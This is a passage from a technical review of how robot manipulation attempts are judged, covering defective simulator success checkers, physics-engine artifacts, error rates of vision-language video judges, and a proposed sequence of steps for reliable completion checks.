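Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers in three steps. Each step depends on the one before, because a condition is unreliable if the measurement it uses is inaccurate.

They first replaced indirect signals with physical ones. A repaired checker treats an object as held if any part of the gripper exerts force on it, and as released otherwise. This rejects the mouse above the stand because the fingers are still pressing on the mouse.

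Next, they made the conditions match the instruction. The repaired checker requires the robot to shake the bottle. It also drops conditions that aren't in the instruction, such as a fixed final position when the robot only has to pick something up.

Finally, the conditions have to hold for one second before the attempt counts as a success, so the falling stack fails. Based on the falling times estimated in the previous section, one second is enough to catch most small objects that are already toppling, but not slow failures.

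A repaired checker can be stricter than the instruction, so the researchers ran the new checkers on 1,233 episodes by the scripted experts. The checkers accepted all of them. The researchers also tested the repairs on the staged states behind the 61 defects to see whether each defect was fixed. Both tests use only known cases, so the checkers could still reject an unusual but correct route that no expert takes.

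### How often learned policies benefit

A program built the 61 defect states on purpose, so they don't show how often policies reach such states. To find out, Song and colleagues scored the same episodes with the original and the repaired checkers, letting each policy continue after the original checker had reported success. This deals with the objection about early verdicts, because a robot that was about to let go could still pass the repaired checker.

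The largest change was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where the verdict changed in 9.1% of episodes (10 of 110). All ten original verdicts were false alarms, meaning successes scored as failures, so VPP's success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The sample was small, with 11 tasks and ten starting layouts for each. The researchers also chose these tasks, and 13 others on RoboCasa365, because the audit had found a defect in them, so the changes don't apply to either benchmark as a whole.

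Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, repairing the checker changed between 3.1% and 5.6% of the verdicts. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures, treating the repaired checker's verdict as the true outcome.

| Policy | Success, original checker (%) | Success, repaired checker (%) | Reported successes that were false (%) | Failures that the original checker passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
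| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 3.4 | 35 |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.3 | 31 |
| Evo-1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 5.8 | 11 |
| X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 6.2 | 10 |
| π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 8 |

Reported successes are more likely to be real when they come from the better policies, but the original checker misses a much larger share of those policies' failures. Guan and colleagues found the same pattern with a video judge as a single policy improved. This comparison is between different policies, and the figure for LingBot-VA is based on only eight changed verdicts. Still, the pattern suggests that how well a checker catches failures can depend heavily on the policy, even when the checker reads the exact state.

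The most common defects in the audit did not change the most verdicts. Of the 205 verdicts that changed across the five policies, 92 came from tasks such as ringing a bell or pressing a stapler, where the robot never touched the object. Another 50 were successes that didn't last, including a phone that tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand, although only three of the 61 defects were of this type. Gripper commands that the checker took for a grasp accounted for 15 changed verdicts, even though reading the command was the most common cause of defects on RoboTwin.

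The errors also affect policies unequally. On the bell task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5 lost all its successes, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. On a task where the robot must place a stapler on a mat, Evo-1 went from no successes to succeeding in most episodes, because the original checker had rejected staplers turned by a few degrees. An average over 50 tasks hides most of these changes. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but some gaps changed. For example, Rex-M1's lead over VPP on RoboDojo shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9.

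### Scores that keep the first success

Even a benchmark that lets the episode continue after the first success may not score what happens next. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) control of a simulated robot. Its evaluator tests the benchmark's success condition at every simulation step and counts the episode as a success if the condition is true at any step, even if the final state is different.

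This rule is sensible because it makes the agent decide for itself when it has finished, as it would in the real world. The evaluator doesn't tell the agent that it has succeeded or end the episode. But under this rule, a robot that puts a cup on a plate and then knocks it off still counts as successful. The 99.0% success rate reported on one benchmark, CaP-Bench, means that the goal state occurred at some moment in 99.0% of the episodes.

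Longer episodes give a robot more chances to pass the check briefly by luck. If each attempt at a placement has a 1% chance of passing without lasting, a robot that tries 20 times has an 18% chance of at least one such pass. Chu and colleagues allow up to 500 turns per episode and compare their success rates with published rates from systems that use different rules. One of these systems counts an episode as failed if the agent runs out of time without declaring the task complete.

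Checks that read the simulator's exact state also raise false alarms. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, about a quarter of the failed OpenRUA episodes that OpenRUA's developers analysed involve a success condition that is missing from the instruction or contradicts it.

In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) let a policy act for one more second after it had passed a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. The goal held for the full second in only 16 of the 47 successful episodes. In one of the others, the mug touched the plate while the gripper still held it, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

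The remaining 31 episodes are not necessarily false successes. The robot may have been adjusting a mug that it later put down properly, and one extra second is too short to tell. Song and colleagues' repaired checkers allow for this by accepting any later one-second period in which the conditions hold throughout. The mug experiment therefore shows that the benchmark often records success before the robot has finished, but it doesn't show what share of attempts ended in failure.

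Requiring the robot to let go of the object avoids some of these errors. *SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on four tasks from SIMPLER-WidowX, a simulated benchmark for a small robot arm. The benchmark counts an episode as successful if the object is on its target, even if the gripper never releases it. *SkillWeaver* also required the gripper to have released the object at the same simulation step. Under this rule, the policy succeeded in 77.1% of episodes on average.

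The paper doesn't give the success rate under the original rule, so the number of attempts that passed without a release is unknown. It also reports only the best of several evaluation runs. With only 24 episodes per task, one episode changes a task's success rate by about four percentage points, so reporting the best run may have raised the result by more than the stricter rule lowered it. The stricter rule also doesn't require the success state to last, so it would accept a cup that has left the fingers and is about to tip off the plate.

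In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues compared a vision-language model's verdicts with those of hand-written rules for each task. The model agreed with the rules 78.8% of the time when it had only images, and 99.5% of the time when it also received object positions and contacts from the simulator. But if a rule and the model omit the same condition, they give the same wrong verdict, and these figures count that as agreement.

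### Verdicts that depend on a few millimetres

Most simulator checkers compare a distance or an angle with a threshold, and a small difference near that threshold reverses the verdict. Mensah and Kress-Gazit built SPECOLA to show how close each attempt came to the threshold. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a signed margin, which is positive when the attempt succeeds. If a mug has to be less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate, a mug at 28 mm has a margin of +2 mm and one at 33 mm has a margin of −3 mm. When a task has several conditions, SPECOLA uses the smallest of their margins. For a condition that must hold for a second, it uses the smallest margin during that second.

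In one task, a robot has to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket. The best attempt passed by 57.9 mm. The worst failed by 448.5 mm because the robot put a carton of juice in the basket instead. Two other attempts looked much alike, with the pudding slightly inside the basket but away from the middle. One passed by 0.056 mm and the other failed by 14.9 mm. In the success rate, each pair counts as one success and one failure, even though the second two attempts were much more alike.

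Such near misses can change a comparison between policies. On the task with the two mugs, the VLA-Adapter policy succeeded in all 50 attempts and π0.5 in 45. All five failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and in each one both mugs were resting on their plates. The instruction requires only that, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit regard all five as false alarms. Without them, the two policies have the same success rate.

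In this task, many of another policy's first successes lasted less than a second. One rule can therefore be too strict about where a mug stands and too lenient about whether the robot has finished placing it. Loosening the threshold would fix only the first error.

A margin also helps people choose which attempts to review when there are thousands. Calculating it made the control loop about 18% slower on average, but didn't change the robot's actions or the results. The margin doesn't show where the threshold should be, so a person still has to look at the attempts with margins near zero and decide.

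### When the simulated state is wrong

Even a checker with the right conditions depends on the simulator to calculate contacts correctly. In the bell task, the simulator reported a point of contact between the gripper and the bell although they were up to 2 cm apart, and the original checker accepted it.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit of such errors. In one RoboTwin episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure. The checker read the simulated state correctly, but a real can would probably have stayed inside.

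The researchers traced the fault to PhysX, the software that calculates motion and collisions for RoboTwin. A fixed threshold in its collision test is too coarse for small pieces of a thin wall, so PhysX sometimes calculates that a can and a basket overlap by about 2 cm when they aren't touching. It then pushes them apart within one step, and removing a 21.5 mm overlap in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

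To find such cases, Zhou and colleagues recorded every simulation step and flagged objects that left a contact faster than the robot or gravity could explain. They then replayed the recorded movements exactly, but limited how fast PhysX could separate the objects.

On five tasks that involve containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of these failures contained an artifact of this kind. In the replay, 21 of the 40 succeeded. Nineteen successful episodes also contained an artifact, and ten of them failed in the replay, so some attempts had passed only because of the faulty physics. An ejected can may land back in the basket, for example. Overall, the success rate on these tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3% in the replay.

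A replay repeats the robot's original movements, so the policy can't respond to a can that is now in a different place. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran new episodes after correcting the threshold. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts on the five tasks, up from 89, with no artifacts. Its success rate on 39 other tasks barely changed, which suggests that the correction didn't simply make the benchmark easier.

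Correcting the checkers had not changed a ranking, but correcting the physics did. The released version of RoboTwin ranked HyVLA first among five models, while the corrected version ranked the five in the same order as tests on a real robot. The artifacts also affect which scenes a policy is tested on. RoboTwin had skipped 22 starting scenes on the can task because its scripted expert failed in them, and an artifact occurred in 16 of those failures.

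The automatic detector's flags need human review. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but on RoboDojo and RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real.

In RoboLab, an object can also stick to an open gripper, which matters for release tests. Zhou and colleagues examined 4,800 episodes and flagged 179 because an object moved with the fingers after the gripper had opened. In ten of the 20 flagged episodes they looked at, the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. In one, a plate rose 10 cm while touching only one finger of a fully open gripper. Measuring the actual finger opening is better than reading the command, but a checker that did so would still count the plate as released. Song and colleagues test whether the gripper exerts force on the object, which would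 catch this error only if the simulator reports the force that holds the plate up.

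## How often do learned video judges accept a failed task, and do more views or frames help?

Researchers often use a video judge to decide whether a real robot's attempt succeeded. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how often these judges are wrong, and a few have tested whether more frames or cameras help.

### From images to a verdict

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is a vision-language model that judges a robot's attempt from the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and, if the robot has other cameras, the last frame from each. In the prompt, the model is told the order of the images and must decide whether the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a dropped object or an unfinished movement counts as a failure.

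A language model gives a score to every possible next word. RoboJev uses only two of these scores, *z*₁ for "true" and *z*₀ for "false", and converts them into a probability of success:

*p* = exp(*z*₁/*T*) / (exp(*z*₀/*T*) + exp(*z*₁/*T*)).

The constant *T* controls how extreme the probabilities are. Chen set it to 0.9 because that value best fitted a separate set of labelled episodes. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", *p* is 0.90. RoboJev reports success when *p* is above 0.5. The full formula also adds about 0.0001 to each score, which is too small to matter here.

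Two numbers describe how such a judge errs. One is *t*, the share of successful attempts that it accepts. The other is *c*, the share of failed attempts that it accepts, as in Guan and colleagues' formula. Studies usually combine them into the balanced accuracy,

(*t* + 1 − *c*) / 2,

which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Some also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Both measures are 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

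A judge can score high accuracy on an unbalanced test while barely distinguishing success from failure. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but the test contained 960 failures and 244 successes, so always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7%. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested the model on 30 failures and 30 successes, it called 58 of the 60 attempts failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

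### Which failures get past Guardian

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in reporting both error rates. Its judge, also called Guardian, compares images from before and after a movement, from several cameras where available, and writes out its observations and reasoning before answering. The researchers trained it on about 31,000 examples and created the failures by altering successful attempts. In simulation, they changed the robot's movements, for example so that the gripper didn't close. For real recordings, they kept the movement but either rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched or replaced the final image with the first.

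Guardian recognised 91% of the successful executions and 76% of the failed ones, so *t* = 0.91 and *c* = 0.24. How often it recognised a failure depended heavily on what had gone wrong.

| Type of failure | Recognised (%) | Accepted as a success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96 | 4 |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89 | 11 |
| Gripper not closed | 86 | 14 |
| Wrong object | 85 | 15 |
| Wrong final state or placement | 61 | 39 |

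A cup that hovers over a plate or stands beside it belongs in the last row. In the "no progress" cases, the last image is the same as the first, so a judge only has to detect that nothing has changed. The row for placements is harder to interpret because it also contains real recordings with rewritten instructions. In one of these, the robot had moved a pot to the correct side, but Guardian missed that the pot was above the burner when the new instruction required it to be below. The 39% therefore includes both misplaced objects and misread prepositions.

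Most of Guardian's mistakes began with a wrong description of the images. A person examined its written reasoning for 300 attempts, 100 from each of three collections of real recordings. Wrong descriptions led to 75%, 68% and 93% of the misjudgments in the three collections. In the rest, Guardian described the images correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

These rates probably make the judge look more reliable than it is, because 2,000 of the 2,293 test attempts came from the two sources that also supplied its training data, although the tasks or surroundings were new.

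### How many reported successes are false

Someone who reads a robot's log wants to know how many of the reported successes really happened, and *c* alone doesn't answer this. If the policy succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the judge correctly accepts a share *st* of all attempts and wrongly accepts (1 − *s*)*c*. The false share of the reported successes is therefore

(1 − *s*)*c* / [(1 − *s*)*c* + *st*].

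The table applies this formula to Guardian's error rates. The last column uses *c* = 0.39, the value if every failure is a wrong state or placement.

| True success rate (%) | Success rate the judge reports (%) | Reported successes that are false (%) | The same, if all failures are misplacements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 78 | 6 | 10 |
| 50 | 58 | 21 | 30 |
| 20 | 37 | 51 | 63 |

With a policy that succeeds one time in five, about half of the successes reported by the same judge are false. If someone used the judge to collect training data from a policy this weak, about half of the stored "good" examples would be failures.

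In the first row, the reported rate of 78% is almost right because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. In 100 attempts, it passes about five failures and rejects about seven successes. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable on single attempts. The reported rates also differ less than the true rates, so a policy that succeeds four times as often as another appears to succeed only about twice as often.

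If *t* and *c* are known, one can work back from the reported rate *R* to the true one:

*s* = (*R* − *c*) / (*t* − *c*).

A reported rate of 37.4% corrects to (0.374 − 0.24) / 0.67 = 20%. The correction works only if *c* is the same for these attempts as for the attempts used to measure it. Guan and colleagues found that *c* rose as their policy improved, so a correction measured on an early version of a policy may be wrong for a later one.

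Pacaud and colleagues also let a robot act on the verdicts. If the judge reported a failure after a step, the system could replan or retry up to three times. On ten simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 45% without a judge to 54% with Guardian. They then ran three tasks, including stacking cups, on a real arm with three cameras. In half the attempts, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working.

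| Judge | Successes in 60 undisturbed attempts | Successes in 60 disturbed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The underlying model, without training on failures | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The underlying model made the robot perform worse when nothing had gone wrong, presumably because its false alarms interrupted attempts that were going well. When people interfered, the model helped a great deal despite being a weak judge, because most attempts would otherwise have failed. Guardian checked the robot's plans as well as its movements, so its gain can't be credited to completion checks alone.

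### Judges on unfamiliar robots

The test by Navasardyan and colleagues is harder because its 2,197 attempts come from fourteen collections, made by different people with different robots. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures happened naturally. People staged the rest or created them afterwards by editing a recording or its label. The thirteen judges were six general vision-language models, two models trained for robot work and five trained to detect failures.

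The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, averaged over the collections. Guardian reached 0.63. The test set-up doesn't explain Guardian's low score, because it scored close to its published results on the two collections its developers had made. On the other eleven it averaged 0.60, while the model it was built from averaged 0.64 without any special training. All five specialised judges scored below the models they were built from. Training on one group's failures seems to have taught them to recognise those failures more than failures in general.

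A balanced accuracy doesn't show how many failures a judge accepts. It fixes only the difference between the two shares, since

*t* − *c* = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1.

Gemini's score of 0.77 means that the share of successes it accepted was 54 percentage points higher than the share of failures it accepted. If it accepted 91% of the successes, as Guardian did, it would also have accepted 37% of the failures. With a policy that succeeds half the time, 29% of its reported successes would then be false. If Gemini was stricter, it would have accepted fewer failures. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report accepted failures and rejected successes separately, with the number of labelled attempts behind each rate.

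One of the fourteen collections contains 30 scripted kitchen tasks, all of them failed, so it directly shows how often a judge accepts a failure. Gemini recognised 12 of the 30 failures and accepted the other 18. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it recognised 22. With so few attempts, Gemini's true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. When the researchers reran Gemini on the same videos with settings that reduce randomness, it recognised 17.

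They read some of Gemma's written reasoning to see how it went wrong. The reasoning often mentioned the uncertain point, but Gemma reported success anyway. In one video, it raised the question of whether a toy at the mouth of a drawer was inside or just outside, but never settled it. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stayed empty, yet Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. Its reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so a lack of reasoning was not the obvious cause.

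The researchers found this lean towards success by reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and most of the errors they read came from one model. Other judges, such as RoboFAC-7B, lean towards failure, so a user can't assume that an untested judge is too lenient or too strict.

The 0.77 can't be split into errors from hidden objects, misleading angles and late falls, because the collections differ in their tasks, cameras and labels and have no common list of failure types. In the cases Navasardyan and colleagues examined, the judges mostly recognised a failure when the robot had moved the wrong object, but mostly missed it when the gripper had closed on nothing or the object had slipped.

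The worst results came from 124 attempts at assembling parts on a standard test board, where the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.52 and never exceeded 0.60. At 0.60, a judge that accepts 90% of the good assemblies also accepts 70% of the bad ones. These videos came from two outside cameras and a wrist camera. As with the peg that stops a millimetre short, the images may not show whether the assembly succeeded, in which case no judge could have done much better. But the judges may also have missed small differences that a trained person would see, and the test can't separate these explanations. The researchers also had the three strongest models vote, which raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.78 at about three times the cost. The vote scored 0.55 on the assembly tasks.

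Chen tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which these results don't include, giving each one four frames from one camera. On 268 attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of trials with a cheap robot arm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.92. Navasardyan and colleagues had given their judges whole videos from three cameras for 300 attempts from the same collection, and the best judge scored 0.78.

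Newer models probably explain part of this improvement. However, Navasardyan and colleagues kept only the attempts by the most successful policy, while Chen's attempts came from seven policies. If better policies fail less visibly, the failures in Chen's set were easier to recognise.

Chen also tested the judges on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that RoboJev's robot training had not covered. The four frontier models scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on these attempts, and RoboJev scored 0.78. A year of progress in general models has therefore not made judges dependable in unfamiliar settings.

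RoboJev scored 0.95 on the 268 attempts with the cheap arm. In the unfamiliar settings, its training on robot videos did not help. Given the same images, the model it started from had an AUROC of 0.900 and RoboJev had 0.890, a difference that could be chance. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable there. The average gap between its stated probability and the actual success rate was 0.03 on the cheap arm and 0.15 in the unfamiliar settings, where the stated probability was often too low.

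A judge's accuracy also depends on whether the video is generated or real. Wan and colleagues report that the developers of GE-Sim 2.0, a system for generating robot videos, measured one judge's accuracy on generated attempts and on real recordings of the same tasks. The results differed by eight percentage points, which they attribute to flaws in the generated pictures.

### What more frames add

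Chen tested RoboJev with only the final frame of each attempt. On the 459 attempts from unfamiliar settings, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.890 with ten frames. Given a random success and a random failure, the judge ranks the failure higher 22% of the time with the final frame and 11% of the time with ten. The extra frames come from the same camera, so this is evidence that seeing more moments of an attempt helps, but it doesn't test whether more viewpoints would.

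This is probably because some outcomes can't be told apart without earlier images, as with the red block that ends up where it started. Earlier frames can also show a cup leaving the gripper in the wrong place, even if the arm hides the cup at the end.

The comparison isn't fully controlled. The model and the attempts were the same, but the prompt has to describe the images, so it presumably changed too, and RoboJev's training had favoured ten frames. Chen's other comparisons are looser still:

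- The model RoboJev was built from had an AUROC of 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, but the wording of the prompt changed as well.
- An earlier RoboJev with four frames reached 0.872, against 0.890 for the current one, which also had different training data.
- RoboJev's AUROC was 0.028 higher than that of GPT-6 Astra, but Astra received four frames and RoboJev ten.

If we take the first two at face value, four frames provide most of the benefit and the next six add about 0.02. More video also doesn't make up for a weaker model. Robometer-4B, a smaller judge that watched the whole clip, had an AUROC of 0.818 on the same attempts and a balanced accuracy of only 0.60.

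Frames sampled at regular intervals can miss short events. If a judge receives ten frames of a 30-second attempt, including the first and the last, the frames are 3.3 seconds apart, and a half-second contact has a 15% chance of appearing in a frame. With 32 frames, the number that Navasardyan and colleagues gave to models that couldn't take video, the chance is about 52%. Chen names contact, spills and recoveries as events that his sampling can miss.

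For some recordings, even a person can't tell whether the robot succeeded. Chen took one video from each of 200 public collections shared by robot users, and one person labelled each video a success, a failure or unclear. That person marked 65 of them, almost a third, as unclear. Chen gives typical reasons for unclear videos, such as a wrist camera that doesn't show the object or the target, or a recording that ends too early, but doesn't say how many of the 65 each reason accounts for. Someone else might have labelled some of the videos differently.

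On the 135 clear videos, RoboJev was right 126 times (93.3%), and the four frontier models scored between 92.6% and 94.1%. Chen doesn't extend these figures to all 200 videos, since RoboJev's accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 63%, if it was wrong about every unclear video, to 95.5%, if it was right about all of them. RoboJev also gives a probability for each unclear video, so a system that applies a 0.5 threshold to every probability would store a verdict for those videos too.

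### What more views add

A second camera at another angle can show that a cup is hovering, so one would expect judges with several views to accept fewer failures. Few studies have tested this by comparing single-view and multi-view judges on the same attempts.

Pacaud and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They kept Guardian's architecture the same and varied the number of cameras and whether the model received their images separately or joined into one large picture. The table shows accuracy in judging executions, averaged over all their test collections.

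| Cameras | Images joined into one picture (%) | Separate images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 69 | 72 |
| Several | 74 | 83 |

The extra cameras raised accuracy by 11 percentage points with separate images, but by only five with joined images. Joining images clutters the input, and it also shrinks each view if the combined image has to fit a limited size. Some systems therefore gain little from having several cameras.

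The benefit of extra views may be larger than 11 points on robots with several cameras, because at least two of the five test collections have only one camera. If accuracy on those two didn't change and all five counted equally, the other three would have gained about 18 points on average.

A little of the gain may come from something other than the extra views. In the same experiment, Guardian's accuracy at judging written plans rose from 82% to 84% when it had several cameras for judging executions, although it always receives a single front view for plans. Versions of the model may therefore differ by two points for other reasons. The table also gives only total accuracy, so we don't know how much of the gain came from fewer false successes and how much from fewer false alarms.

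Comparing different collections can't show whether more views help. In the results of Navasardyan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash averages 0.80 on the seven collections with one view and 0.73 on the six with two or more, but those six include the assembly tasks, which are hard from every angle. People may also install more cameras where one isn't enough.

Google DeepMind's claims for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 have the same weakness. Graesser and Xu write that the model is better than its predecessor at detecting success and at combining several camera streams, including when objects block part of the view. Their chart, which reports the company's own figures, gives separate results for success detection with a single view and with several views. The two tests use different examples, and Graesser and Xu warn that the results aren't comparable. The chart can therefore show that the new model beats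 the old one on each test, but not how much the additional cameras contribute.

Chen gives one direct comparison of camera views, for the two attempts at placing a ring on a peg that illustrate his paper. With images from three cameras, RoboJev put the probability of success at 0.995 for the successful attempt and 0.022 for the failed one. With the front camera alone, it gave 0.988 and 0.026. The extra views changed little, but Chen had chosen clear examples in which the front view already showed whether the attempt succeeded.

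A view helps only if the judge uses it, which it didn't in the case of the grapes on the table. Giving the judge less to look at might therefore help. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini the instruction and four frames, and asked it to mark the part of the image that would show whether the attempt had worked. They then cropped the videos from fixed cameras to this part and gave them back to Gemini for a verdict. The average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but spoiled 160 that had been right, and on the 30 failed kitchen tasks the judge recognised 15 failures, down from 17 without cropping.

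In a second experiment, with Gemma as the judge, the score was 0.768 without cropping and 0.787 with it. Blacking out everything outside the marked area gave 0.784, while enlarging the cropped part to the original size gave only 0.774. Cropping apparently helped by removing distractions, not by making the picture sharper.

Zooming in on an image can help when the answer depends on fine detail that the image contains. Graesser and Xu report that their model read gauges and other instruments correctly 86% of the time, and 93% when it could zoom in and run its own calculations. They switched this ability off for the success-detection tests, so we don't know whether it helps in checking that a task is complete.

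## How should a completion check be built to withstand these errors?

None of the remedies described so far deals with all four causes of a false success. Withdrawing the gripper uncovers a hidden cup but doesn't show that the cup is about to fall, and a longer wait doesn't help with a peg that sits one millimetre too high. A check therefore has to combine several remedies, and some of them only work after others:

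1. State the physical condition that the instruction requires.
2. Let go of the object and withdraw the gripper.
3. Wait.
4. Look from more than one direction.
5. Run a physical test if images can't decide.
6. Look again before a later step relies on the result.

### Why the steps come in this order

The success condition comes first because it determines what the other steps have to look for. "Put the cup on the plate" could become "the cup stands upright, only the plate supports it, the gripper isn't touching it, and all of this stays true for three seconds." *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, defines one of its tasks similarly. The robot must release a TV remote so that it lies fully within the coffee table's top and the table supports it. The attempt fails if the remote hangs in the gripper or sticks out over the edge.

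Loose wording also makes video judges inconsistent. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings of real robots under several wordings of the same instruction. For 613 of the recordings, the wordings differed only in vocabulary, yet GPT-5.1 rated 15.3% of these as a failure under one wording and a success under another. A fixed list of conditions would at least give the judge the same wording every time.

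A completion check should test what the robot measures, not what it commands. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) describes UniCraft, a system in which language models write programs for several kinds of robot. UniCraft requires a measured result for every movement, and a commanded movement that the arm didn't complete counts as a failure. RoboTwin's checkers instead read the command sent to the gripper, so they accepted a mouse that was still between the fingers.

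The robot has to withdraw its gripper before it waits. Otherwise the wait tests the grip and not the placement, and the withdrawal can still pull the cup over afterwards. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes trials of a coffee-making robot in which placing the filter counts as a success only if the robot has released it and withdrawn the gripper, and the filter rests stably on the cup's rim.

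If letting go could cause damage, as with a full cup, the robot should also look before it opens the gripper. This early look can prevent a bad release, but it can't confirm that the cup will stand on its own, because the gripper may still be holding it up.

The check relies on a picture taken after the wait, because an earlier one may show a cup that is tipping but has not yet fallen. Another picture at the start of the wait helps detect slow movement. A robot with a movable camera can move it to the second viewpoint during the wait.

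The robot should check the pictures before it runs a physical test, because the test takes time and can spoil a good result. If the pictures already show the cup lying on the table, the robot doesn't need to test it. After a test, the robot has to wait and look again, since the test may have moved something.

The test also has to be as demanding as the movement that follows. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), a simulated robot dropped a figurine while carrying it, then grasped it differently and confirmed the grip during a slower lift. A slow lift can confirm that the gripper is holding the figurine, but the grip may still fail when the arm speeds up. In another episode, a ladle slipped during the lift, and after a new grasp it slipped again while the robot's base was moving.

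The last look is needed because the scene may have changed since the earlier checks. Wang and colleagues name later actions that undo finished parts of a task as one of four main reasons why some of their tasks remained unsolved. A last look can also catch a result that was wrong from the start. Li and colleagues describe a physical gantry (an arm on an overhead frame) that dismantles electric vehicle batteries. In one set-up, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success, in which the system's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place. Looking at the screws at the start of the next step, instead of relying on the inventory, could have revealed the error.

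### Applying the steps to the cup

The table follows an empty cup that the robot has to put on a plate and then carry to the sink on that plate.

| Step | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the condition | A rule that tests only horizontal position and so accepts a hovering cup | The sensors may not show whether the condition is true |
| Let go and withdraw | A cup hidden behind the gripper, or one that only the gripper holds up | A cup behind the plate can look as if it is on it |
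| Wait three seconds | A cup that is already toppling | Something may push the cup later |
| Look from a second direction | A cup in front of or behind the plate | The base may rest on the plate's rim with a tilt too slight to see |
| Lift the plate by one centimetre | A cup that slides or tips when the plate moves | The cup may slide only when the arm moves faster |
| Look again before carrying the plate | A cup that has fallen or moved since the first look | The cup may fall on the way to the sink |

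Withdrawal and the second view address occlusion and depth ambiguity, waiting and the last look address delayed failure, and the lift addresses perceptual aliasing. The lift is a small trial of what the robot is about to do anyway. It would be a bad test for a full cup, because it could cause the spill it is meant to prevent.

Measurements from real robots support some of these steps. In an experiment by Pacaud and colleagues that included real recordings, using several cameras raised a judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Li, He and colleagues found on a real arm that a record of forces improved decisions when images were ambiguous, although the policy used the record to choose its next movement, not to check the result. The automatic grasp labels of Levine and colleagues show that physical tests can run on a large scale, but not how accurate the labels were.

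Researchers use withdrawal and waiting when they score real robots, but the studies don't show how many verdicts these steps changed, because each study used a single definition of success. The coffee robot went through 100 trials for each of four conditions and two steps of its task, all scored the same way. Ge and colleagues scored all their trials with the three-second window. The best numbers for waiting come from simulation. In the audit by Song and colleagues, about a quarter of the verdicts that changed were successes that didn't last.

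The evidence that stating the condition helps also comes from simulation, since Song and colleagues corrected their checkers' conditions only there. The advice to look again before each later step is based on reasoning alone. None of these studies tested the six steps together.

### Why a second check may add little

Suppose that two checks each accept 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But two cameras often fail together because the same gripper blocks both. Suppose this happens in 15% of failures. Each check then accepts these 15 failures in every 100, plus five of the other 85 (5.9%). If the errors on the other 85 are independent, the share of failures that both checks accept is

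0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 15.3%.

More generally, if each check accepts a share *c* and a share *b* fools both for a common reason, both accept

*b* + (*c* − *b*)² / (1 − *b*).

A third check with the same blind spot would lower the result from 15.3% to 15.02%, and no number of such checks could bring it below 15%.

A weaker check can help more than a second camera if it fails for a different reason. Suppose a physical test misses 30% of failures, but its errors are unrelated to what the camera sees. The test and one camera, which misses 20%, would together accept 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of failures, less than half the share that two cameras accept.

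The next table applies this to a policy that succeeds half the time. Each check accepts 95% of real successes, and the calculation assumes that the two checks reject successes independently.

| Checks | Failures accepted (%) | Real successes rejected (%) | Reported successes that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 5 | 17.4 |
| Two checks with a shared blind spot | 15.3 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
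| Two checks with independent errors | 4 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Adding the check with the shared blind spot nearly doubles the number of rejected successes but lowers the share of false reports by only three percentage points. A shared blind spot may also be why a vote among three video judges hardly improved accuracy in the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues. The judges saw the same videos, so none of them could see what the camera missed.

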